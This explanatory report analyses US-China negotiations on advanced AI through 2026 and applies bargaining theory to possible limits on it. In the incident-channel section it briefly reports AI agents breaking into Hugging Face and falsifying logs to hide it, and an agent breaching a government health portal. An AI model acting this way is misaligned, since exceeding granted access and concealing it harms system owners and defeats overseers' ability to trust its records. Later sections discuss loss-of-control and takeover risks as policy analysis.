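# Negotiating limits on advanced AI: bargaining power, deadlock and the choice of counterparties

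## What governments are negotiating about, and what they have agreed

Since 2024 the United States and China have held talks, with long gaps between them, about the dangers of advanced AI. The term covers the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the systems that developers expect to follow them. Officials on both sides worry that terrorists or criminals will misuse such systems, that a system will act outside its operators' control, and that machines will make a military crisis move faster than people can follow. Some researchers and legislators want the two states to go further and restrict what anyone may build. That would be a form of arms control, in which rivals agree to limits on developing, holding or using a military capability.

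President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Their governments have agreed to hold a dialogue, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has accepted any limit on the AI it may develop.

### What a deal could limit

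An AI model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes enormous amounts of text and other data. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in single operations, mostly additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 9 × 10²⁵, operations. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

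The same arithmetic explains why most proposals start with chips and data centres. Nvidia's H200, a chip made for AI work, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 of them. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. An installation like that needs a building, a grid connection and a supplier, and very few companies can make the chips. Inspectors can count chips but not ideas, and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

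Limiting compute is still an imperfect way to control AI. Training methods improve, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year. Developers also use more and more compute after training, by letting a model reason at length before it answers, and a limit on training doesn't cover that. A company can also rent chips abroad instead of owning them. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this for Chinese firms on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

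A deal could limit capabilities instead. The parties might agree, for instance, that nobody will release a model able to break into well-defended networks unaided until it has certain safeguards. This comes closer to the actual danger, but a model can be tested only once it exists, and testers tend to find what they thought to look for. Limits on research would cover particular lines of work, such as using AI systems to design their successors, but much of that work looks like any other programming from the outside. Limits on deployment would govern who may use a finished model and for what. Military use is the kind of deployment where states have the longest experience of making rules for each other.

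What the parties choose to limit also affects who gives up more. VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, a report by Vietnam's state broadcaster, cites a Stanford University index that put the best American model only about 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. The same report gives the United States 5,427 data centres, about ten times as many as any other country, though this count covers data centres of every kind and is at best a rough guide to AI computing. If the two countries' models are close in capability but the United States has far more computing power, a cap on total computing would constrain the United States first, while a cap on capability would constrain both at about the same time.

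The word "superintelligence" now has two meanings. Researchers use it for a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, which is roughly the sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in a 2014 book. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, meant this when he wrote in November 2026, as VOA reported, that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The US government uses the word much more broadly. In September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force. The order does not imply that machines have reached that level, as VOV noted. An "SI incident" in an American official's remarks therefore means an AI incident of any kind.

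### A ladder of commitments

Agreements between rivals differ in how much each side must give up. A five-level scale, from least to most demanding, makes them easier to compare.

| Rung | What the parties undertake | An older example | A possible form for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To meet and exchange views | US-Russian talks on strategic stability, 2021 | Meetings of officials on AI risks |
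| Confidence-building measure | To exchange information or keep a channel open, with no limit on any capability | The Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | Warnings about AI incidents |
| Rule on use | To refrain from certain uses of a capability that each side may keep | The Geneva Protocol of 1925, against the use of chemical and biological weapons in war | A human decision before any nuclear launch |
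| Cap on development | To build nothing beyond an agreed level | The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, with its tonnage limits on battleships | A ceiling on training compute or on a tested capability |
| Moratorium | To stop an activity altogether, for a period or until some condition holds | The pause in nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961 | A halt to training more capable models |

More demanding agreements are mostly harder to check. If one side stops coming to a dialogue, the other knows at once. A breach of a rule on how AI is used may go undetected, since nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer or a program approved a strike. A cap requires measurements in peacetime, probably inside the other side's facilities. A moratorium demands more of the parties than a cap, but inspectors may find it easier to police, because any large training run would be a breach and they would not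 have to work out how large it was.

An agreement's rung does not determine how firmly it binds the parties. Governments can sign a treaty just to set up a hotline, or agree informally to something as large as a moratorium. The nuclear test pause of 1958 rested on parallel declarations, and it ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. On AI, Washington and Beijing have mostly published separate accounts of what they agreed, so the firmness of their commitments depends a good deal on whether those accounts match.

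### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American officials came from the White House and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting was a dialogue, the lowest level of engagement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

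Biden and Xi themselves made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The rule concerns how AI is used, and it required little of Washington at least, which had announced the same policy for its own arsenal in 2022. China's agreement was new. The two sides did not define "control" or provide a way to check it, and the rule covered no other military use of AI.

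Another gap in US-China talks on AI followed. As of July 2026, the first such talks under the Trump administration had yet to take place and were planned for that September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

### Beijing, May 2026

The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry gave different accounts of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, Chinese purchases of American farm goods worth at least $17 billion a year, rare earths, beef and poultry. It does not mention AI. On 19 May, however, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments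 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) linked the decision to both countries' growing concern about misuse of powerful systems.

So for some months only one of the two parties had published the commitment, until the Americans confirmed it in writing in September. A government can leave an agreement out of its own account for reasons of audience or timing, so an omission from the later record does not prove that there was no agreement. Outside specialists were wary at the time. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The Beijing agreement to have a dialogue falls a little short of the first rung on the ladder.

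### Washington, September 2026

US and Chinese officials held the first AI talks of the Trump years just before Xi's state visit, alongside trade consultations, Xinhua reported on 21 September in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used these meetings to press for a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

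Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments included AI in their lists of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, reprints the two passages. According to the American list, the countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's dangers and uses, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed on a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". According to the Chinese list, they agreed on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and on a channel for "AI incidents".

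The two governments' accounts match almost word for word in substance but use different names for the technology. The White House announced that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and other outlets reported. China's list of eight "deliverables and understandings", published in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect as long as both sides mean AI in general. It could matter if a later text tried to regulate superintelligence in the researchers' sense, because the American term would then cover both a chatbot and a machine that outthinks humanity.

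The dialogue is on the first rung. The incident channel is on the second, as the first confidence-building measure the two countries have agreed on specifically for AI. Commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. When Trump announced the channel, he was reluctant to add further guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

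Several specialists told VOA what the channel would need before it could work. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps without supervision) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Then they would have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover only incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that forces a hospital to close.

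Two incidents from 2026 show how the wording could affect what counts. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The first incident would count under Triolo's test, but the second might not, since Australia is not one of the two countries. Possibly neither would count under Chan's test. Secrecy complicates any threshold, because an honest report of a research accident reveals to a rival something about what the laboratory was building. Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

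There is some agreement about where to begin. Scholars writing for Tsinghua University in Beijing called misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, and proposed confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. Neither government has to admit a fault of its own to discuss such misuse. Accidents inside the big laboratories, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings treated separately from deliberate attacks, would be harder to discuss.

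The summit added one more item to the second rung. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in the Chinese wording. The memorandum covers military encounters in general, and neither government has tied it to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the three days. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought results on this scale might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

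### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, a week before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share their methods for checking powerful models ahead of a launch and for making sure that people stay in charge of them, The Straits Times reported. Exchanging testing methods would be another confidence-building measure, arguably more useful than a hotline, because a later deal on capabilities would need tests that both sides trusted. The exchange would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed the tests.

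Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the Chinese account, Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The White House had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. It is unclear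 whether the AI dialogue held a session in Shenzhen separate from the presidents' meeting.

A day later, on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

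Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way in the same interview. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, that would cover a drone selecting a target, or the warship guns that can already fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would permit both, provided a person had ordered the operation. Hardly any government would have to change its practice to comply with this second version. It also fits American plans better. Frudd (2026) notes in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities.

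The Shenzhen understanding is a rule on use, on the same rung of the ladder as the Lima statement of 2024. It is wider than Lima, since it covers major military action of any kind, but much weaker in form, since Lima appeared in both governments' texts. China's silence does not show that Bessent made it up, since Washington left an AI agreement out of its own account in May. Xi's line about human control does not confirm Bessent's version either. Xi had already used nearly identical words about AI in general, in a speech published by Fudan University, and those words do not mention armed forces. A Chinese text that mentioned military decisions would settle the point.

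Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supported the idea behind the understanding. He told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if there are no clear limits on which decisions stay with people. His point is also a criticism of what the presidents have agreed so far, because a person who approves whatever the machine recommends would satisfy a rule that requires only human involvement.

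### Trump's objection and Xi's offer

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews contrasted Trump's and Xi's positions in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). VOA quoted Trump as declaring that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. At APEC he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that "we have to watch".

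Trump sounded more open to arrangements with Xi alone. Back in Washington, Frudd reported, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Perhaps he objects to rules made by international bodies but will accept a few that he makes with Xi. That would leave room for the second and third rungs, but probably not for a cap, which would control the technology by definition. On the race itself, Bessent told CNBC, "we must stay ahead", and the military understanding had nothing to do with that competition.

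Xi's requests are modest, since communication and coordination belong on the two lowest rungs. At the White House in September he also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. With American export controls in force, that is at least partly a request for looser restrictions. In these statements, Xi does not offer to limit what Chinese laboratories may train.

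Calls for a moratorium, the strictest option, have come from outside the two governments. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, responded to Wang's essay by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said that it could not wait until 2027. As domestic law, such a moratorium would bind only American developers unless other countries joined.

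### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. No AI agenda for that meeting had surfaced by 3 December, when *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) described the meeting as days away. The military memorandum was still unfinished. The two armed forces had held working-group meetings in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, but progress was slow because officials in the US administration disagreed about the memorandum. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint statement in Shenzhen that dealt with nuclear risk reduction among other subjects, but The Korea Times did not list AI as one of them.

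Officials still have work left over from the autumn. They have to set a threshold for reporting incidents and decide who will answer messages on the channel. No published agreement yet includes the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. Until there is a text of the military understanding, no one can say which of Bessent's versions of it the two presidents accepted.

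## The range of possible deals and how gains are divided

Neither Trump nor Xi has agreed to slow his country's laboratories. Whether they could agree on a limit depends first on what each expects to happen without one, which is called his no-agreement outcome. A related term is BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", the best course open to a party if talks fail. For advanced AI, the no-agreement outcome is mostly a continuation of the present, in which both countries keep building and each has some chance of winning, of losing, or of a disaster that harms both.

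A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than go without an agreement. The economist Abhinay Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates this with a house sale. Aruna will sell for no less than £50,000, and Mohan will pay no more than £70,000. Any price between those limits leaves both better off, and these prices form the bargaining range. If Mohan would pay only £45,000, there would be no range, and the two could not agree on a sale however skilled they were at negotiating.

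Bargaining power decides where in the range the price falls. Aruna has more of it if she can push Mohan close to £70,000. Power over the terms is separate from whether a range exists. A weak state can still get a deal, on poor terms, as long as the other side gains something too. There may be no deal for a very strong state, because nothing the other side is willing to offer is better than what the strong state expects to have without one.

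### Sharing ten units

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) asked what two rational, equally skilled people who know each other's preferences should expect from a bargain. He measured each person's gain relative to no cooperation and set a few conditions. The two should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If their situations are identical, they should do equally well. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change their choice. Nash proved that the only rule that fits these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

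Suppose a leader and a follower in AI can share 10 units of value if they reach an agreement. Without one, the leader expects 4 and the follower 2. If the leader's share is x, its gain is x − 4 and the follower's is (10 − x) − 2 = 8 − x. The product of their gains, (x − 4)(8 − x), is zero when x is 4 or 8 and largest halfway between, at 6. The leader therefore gets 6 and the follower 4. Each gets 2 more than it would without an agreement, so the leader's larger share comes entirely from its better alternative.

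If the follower's no-agreement value falls from 2 to 1, the product becomes (x − 4)(9 − x), which peaks at x = 6.5, and the follower gets 3.5. The follower loses half a unit even though the total is the same and nobody has carried out a threat. Governments therefore have a reason to worsen each other's no-agreement prospects before they negotiate, for example by restricting the sale of chips.

If instead the leader's no-agreement value rises to 9 while the follower's stays at 2, the two would need 11 units between them and have only ten, so there is no range of possible deals. In this example, a leader's growing confidence improves its terms until its no-agreement value reaches 8, after which no deal can satisfy both sides.

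The equal gains in this example depend on the parties being able to transfer value to each other, as they could with money. Negotiating limits on AI is usually more like barter. The United States can't transfer part of a cap on training runs to China, and what one side gives up may be worth much more or less to the other. The parties can compensate by trading concessions on different issues, which negotiators call issue linkage.

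Muthoo's article also distinguishes two kinds of payoff a party can get without an agreement. If another buyer offers Aruna £55,000, she can accept only by ending her talks with Mohan, so this is an outside option. The pleasure of living in the house while they haggle is an inside option. An outside option matters only if it beats what she would get from Mohan anyway. If he were already willing to pay £60,000, he could safely ignore her threat to sell for £55,000.

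In the ten-unit example, if 4 and 2 are what the parties would get by walking out for good, two equally patient parties will split the total 5 and 5, because neither would gain by leaving. They will split it 6 and 4 only if 4 and 2 are what they receive while they disagree, or what they would be left with if an outside event ended the talks. AI mostly fits this second case, because both countries can keep training models while they negotiate. The leading country should therefore improve its terms more by making progress during the talks than by threatening to leave them.

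### What patience is worth

Nash's rule picks a result without describing how the parties haggle. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled bargaining as a process in which two parties take turns making offers, with no deadline, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. A discount factor, δ, measures each party's patience. With a δ of 0.9, a unit received one round later is worth 0.9 now.

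A party making an offer has to give the other only as much as the other could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round. Call the first party's share a when it makes the offer, and the second party's share b when the second does. Then a = 1 − δ₂b and b = 1 − δ₁a. Combining the two equations gives the first party's share:

a = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, the first gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent, slightly more than half because it makes the first offer. If its own factor rises to 0.95 and the other's stays at 0.9, it gets 0.1/0.145, or about 69 percent. The more patient party still gets about 66 percent if the other makes the first offer. In the earlier example, where the leader and follower divide a surplus of four units, a leader with this advantage in patience who also makes the first offer would end up with about 6.8 of the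 ten units instead of 6.

Real bargainers don't always behave as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, players with unequal discount factors responded to the incentives, but learning and ideas of fairness also affected what they agreed. To explain how far the results departed from the theory, the researchers had to allow for a tendency to refuse lopsided offers. A government might likewise turn down 3.2 units when the alternative is 2, particularly if it has to defend the deal at home.

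Muthoo compares patience to a union's strike fund or a firm's stock of finished goods, which let their owners hold out longer. In AI, a state that is gaining on its rival loses little by waiting, but one that thinks a catastrophe may be close loses a lot, because its rival and its own companies keep building during the talks. Risk aversion also weakens a party's position, because the more it fears a breakdown, the more it will concede to prevent one. So the government that takes the dangers most seriously may get the worst terms, unless it can make the other side as worried as it is.

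### Would a state that expects to win sign?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) quantifies this problem. It proposes fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what a chip has done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. An appendix contains a simple model of two powers deciding whether to join such an agreement and whether to keep it.

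The model gives each side a value of 1 for life under an equal agreement. Winning a race has a value U(W), which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 in their main example. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI or a war between the racing powers. A state that races can therefore expect:

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning

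If this product is above 1, the state prefers the race. With a winning value of 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, it passes 1 when the chance of winning is above 74 percent. The 10 percent is partly a judgement. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and assume that the risk would be higher if states did not coordinate.

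They then consider a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning and conclude that it might still join, given plausible values. It would not join at the values in their own example, where the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, against 1 for an equal treaty. It would join only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 17 percent or the value of winning fell below about 1.39. Either change is plausible, but the leader could also plausibly refuse.

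One of the general thresholds in the appendix also contains an error. The appendix gives the risk above which no chance of winning could tempt a state as 1/U(W), but the model's inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). With a winning value of 1.5, the threshold is one third rather than two thirds, so danger alone deters a state at a much lower risk than the printed formula implies.

A leader that refuses an equal treaty may still accept an unequal one. Aarne and Petrie point out that the follower could offer concessions until the leader valued the agreement more than the race. In their example, the follower has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.27 to it. It could give up as much as 0.73 of its share and still be better off than if it raced, while the leader needs a concession of only 0.08 to prefer the agreement.

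One can apply Nash's rule to the same model by assuming that the follower loses exactly as much from a concession as the leader gains. The two sides then have two units to share if they agree. The results below assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Race is worth to leader | Race is worth to follower | Least the leader must receive beyond an equal deal | Nash split, leader and follower |
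|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.43 and 0.57 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 1.41 and 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Nothing | 1.36 and 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.21 | Nothing | 1.32 and 0.69 |

Every row has a range of possible deals, including the rows where the leader would reject equal terms. In every row, the leader also gets more than it would under equal terms, even where it would have accepted them. The range disappears only if racing is worth more than two units to the two states together. If winning is worth 2.5 and the risk is 10 percent, for example, the leader would want 1.8 and the follower 0.45, a total of 2.25, which is more than an agreement could supply.

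In practice, the follower could accept a cap at the leader's present level, which would preserve the leader's advantage, or make concessions on trade. China's purchases of aircraft and farm goods in May 2026 are the kind of concession a government can add to a deal, although neither government has tied those purchases to AI. A permanent lead is harder to concede, and a follower that accepts one may value the agreement much less than the model's simple transfers suggest.

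The table also assumes that both sides agree about the danger. Suppose that both initially put it at 5 percent, and then the leader alone raises its estimate to 30 percent. The leader's share under Nash's rule drops from 1.43 to 1.28. If the follower becomes equally worried, the leader's share recovers slightly, to 1.32. A leader therefore has a reason to sound calm in negotiations even when its own scientists are worried, but also to share alarming evidence if it thinks the other side will believe it.

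Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is greatly simplified. States would probably rather lose to a human rival than be wiped out by a machine. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the value of racing would rise from 0.27 to 0.49 for the follower, which could then concede less in a deal, and to 1.13 for the leader. The model also treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, but a state far ahead could use some of its lead to make its systems safer. That would make racing more attractive to the state whose consent is hardest to get.

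### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The leader's calculation would change if building superintelligence were nearly as dangerous for the winner as for everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, about superintelligence as researchers use the term. They are responding to Americans who want a state programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build it before China does. They accept their opponents' assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that those assumptions support restraint.

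The dispute is about which of two games the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state does best to hold back if the other does, so it races only if it expects the other to race. Agreement then requires confidence in the other side, but no change in what either side wants.

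Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This requires a leap in capability too fast for rivals to match, and a system able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. If progress is gradual, rivals can keep up or intervene, and the argument does not apply. They accept this and say that the usual American aim, a general lead in technology, need not involve a race to superintelligence. But that general lead seems to be what Bessent meant when he said that the United States had to stay ahead, so their argument does not apply to much of the present competition.

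Katzke and Futerman next assume that states understand what superintelligence would do and care above all about survival, a view that international-relations scholars call defensive realism. This is a generous reading of the people who want to race. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which goes beyond survival. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that wants only to survive would put the value of winning close to 1, and almost any risk of catastrophe would make it prefer the treaty. A state that also wants dominance would put the value higher and might choose to race even if it understood the risk.

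Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises, the first of which is war. A nuclear power that expects a rival's project to leave it defenceless has a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. It could also try to steal the research, which would erase the rival's lead if it succeeded and give the nuclear power more reason to attack if it failed. The rival could avoid this only if the nuclear power did not understand the stakes, if such a huge project could be hidden, or if the nuclear power thought it could win the race itself. In the last case, the race would be so close that neither state could pause for safety without risking defeat.

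They also expect a race to make loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage implies that AI improves very rapidly, which leaves little time to develop methods of control, and competition draws money and researchers away from that work. Losing control would also be more dangerous, because a system able to overwhelm the world's armies could overwhelm its makers. Finally, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

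How much these dangers matter depends on who is deciding. A president or party leader who expects to control the system may not see concentrated power as a loss. It would also change a one-party state less than a democracy. The risk of war is more equal for both sides, but it depends on the rival noticing in time and being willing to risk nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that a limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack, might look safer to the rival than permanent inferiority.

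They illustrate their conclusion with a grid of payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. For the argument to work, a state that races alone must get 2 and the one that held back must get nothing. (Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the published grid has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round. Restraint would then be best whatever the other side did, and trust would be unnecessary.)

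Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could survive even if verification is far from perfect.

This result depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 6, a state would need 20 percent confidence in the other's restraint to hold back itself; at 9, it would need 50 percent. From 10 upwards, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe come from competition between two projects, or get worse because of it. A state that builds alone while its rival keeps a treaty has more time to work on safety, so its payoff could well be higher than 2, though it would still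 risk an attack if the rival found out.

Another example in the same paper implies that a government would need much more confidence in its rival before holding back. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they refrain, they see a 20 percent chance that China builds it, which they consider as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a realist government would build. On these numbers, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident in Chinese restraint, compared with 11 percent in the earlier example. The new example leaves out war, and a risk of war much above 10 percent would reverse the choice. Still, the wide gap between the two examples means that the premises alone do not establish a trust dilemma, which also depends on how dangerous building alone would be and how much a government wants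 to win.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is most convincing for governments that fear AI and mainly want to be safe. For them, it lowers both sides' reservation values and widens the bargaining range. It doesn't settle how they would divide the gains, and a government that expects to win could fully accept the danger and still ask for compensation for stopping.

### Reading Japan's instructions, 1921

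Nash assumed that each party knows what the other wants. Governments usually hide their reservation values, the worst terms they would accept, because a rival that knew them would have little reason to offer anything better. The United States found out Japan's reservation value at the Washington Naval Conference, which opened on 12 November 1921.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, wanted the United States, Britain and Japan to hold battleships and other capital ships in a ratio of 5–5–3, which would give Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage. Japan's delegates insisted on 70 percent. Meanwhile, Herbert Yardley's small office in New York, later famous as the American Black Chamber, was reading Tokyo's telegrams to the delegation.

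The US Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* describes the decisive message, which Tokyo sent on 28 November to Admiral Kato, the head of its delegation. Tokyo told him that it wished to avoid a clash with Britain and especially America, and that he could accept 5–5–3 if pressed. Yardley's staff had decoded and translated the telegram by 2 December, which he later compared to seeing an opponent's hole card in stud poker. Hughes kept pressing, and about a week later Japan agreed.

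The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. At 70 percent of the American tonnage, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The additional 52,500 tons equals one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted. Yardley had a staff of fourteen during the conference, and his office never cost more than about $50,000 a year.

Without the telegram, Hughes would have had to weigh each further demand against the chance that the Japanese would go home. He might have thought it safer to settle at 65 percent. Once he knew Japan's instructions, he could hold out for 60 with little risk of losing the treaty.

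It is harder to say how much the decrypts changed the result. Hughes had asked for roughly this ratio on the opening day, before Tokyo sent the telegram, and Japan might have accepted it anyway to avoid a clash. Tokyo also got something it valued in exchange for the extra tonnage, because the treaty froze fortifications on many Pacific islands. Pushing a party to its limit can also cause problems later. Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

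The Defense Department history warns that it may be only 80 percent true, because of incomplete records and faulty memories. The US Army credits Yardley's team with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages and agrees that knowing Japan's minimum gave the Americans a powerful position, but it places the discovery shortly before the conference. Nedved (2023) also concludes that the Americans learned Japan would settle for less than its negotiators sought. Hughes used decrypts in a separate dispute with Japan over the Pacific island of Yap, a junction for undersea cables. According to the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, he got what he wanted on the cable to Guam despite a weak bargaining position.

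A comparable secret in AI talks would be a government's private estimate of its chances and of the danger. Suppose the leader in Aarne and Petrie's model tells the follower that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, while its own scientists put it at 30. At 5 percent, the follower would have to concede at least 0.14 to get a treaty, but at 30 percent the leader would gladly sign an equal one. A follower that obtained the private estimate could therefore refuse to make that concession, provided it believed the document was real. It might doubt this, because the leader would have an incentive to leak a more confident estimate.

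## Leverage: chips, minerals, technical lead and threats

Hughes did well in 1921 because he knew the worst terms Japan would accept. A government can also try to change the worst terms the other side will accept, by making refusal more painful or agreement more attractive. A means of doing this is leverage if the government's use of it depends on how the other side responds.

That condition distinguishes leverage from capability, which is what a state is able to do, and from pressure in general. Suppose the leader in the ten-unit example imposes a sanction that takes 1 unit from the follower, and promises to lift it when they sign. Failing to agree is now worse for the follower, so it settles for 3.5 units instead of 4. If the sanction stays in force whether or not they sign, it takes 1 unit from the follower's no-agreement value and 1 from the value to the follower of every possible deal.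 The follower then has as much to gain from signing as before and no reason to concede more, so it ends up poorer but the leader's share stays at 6.

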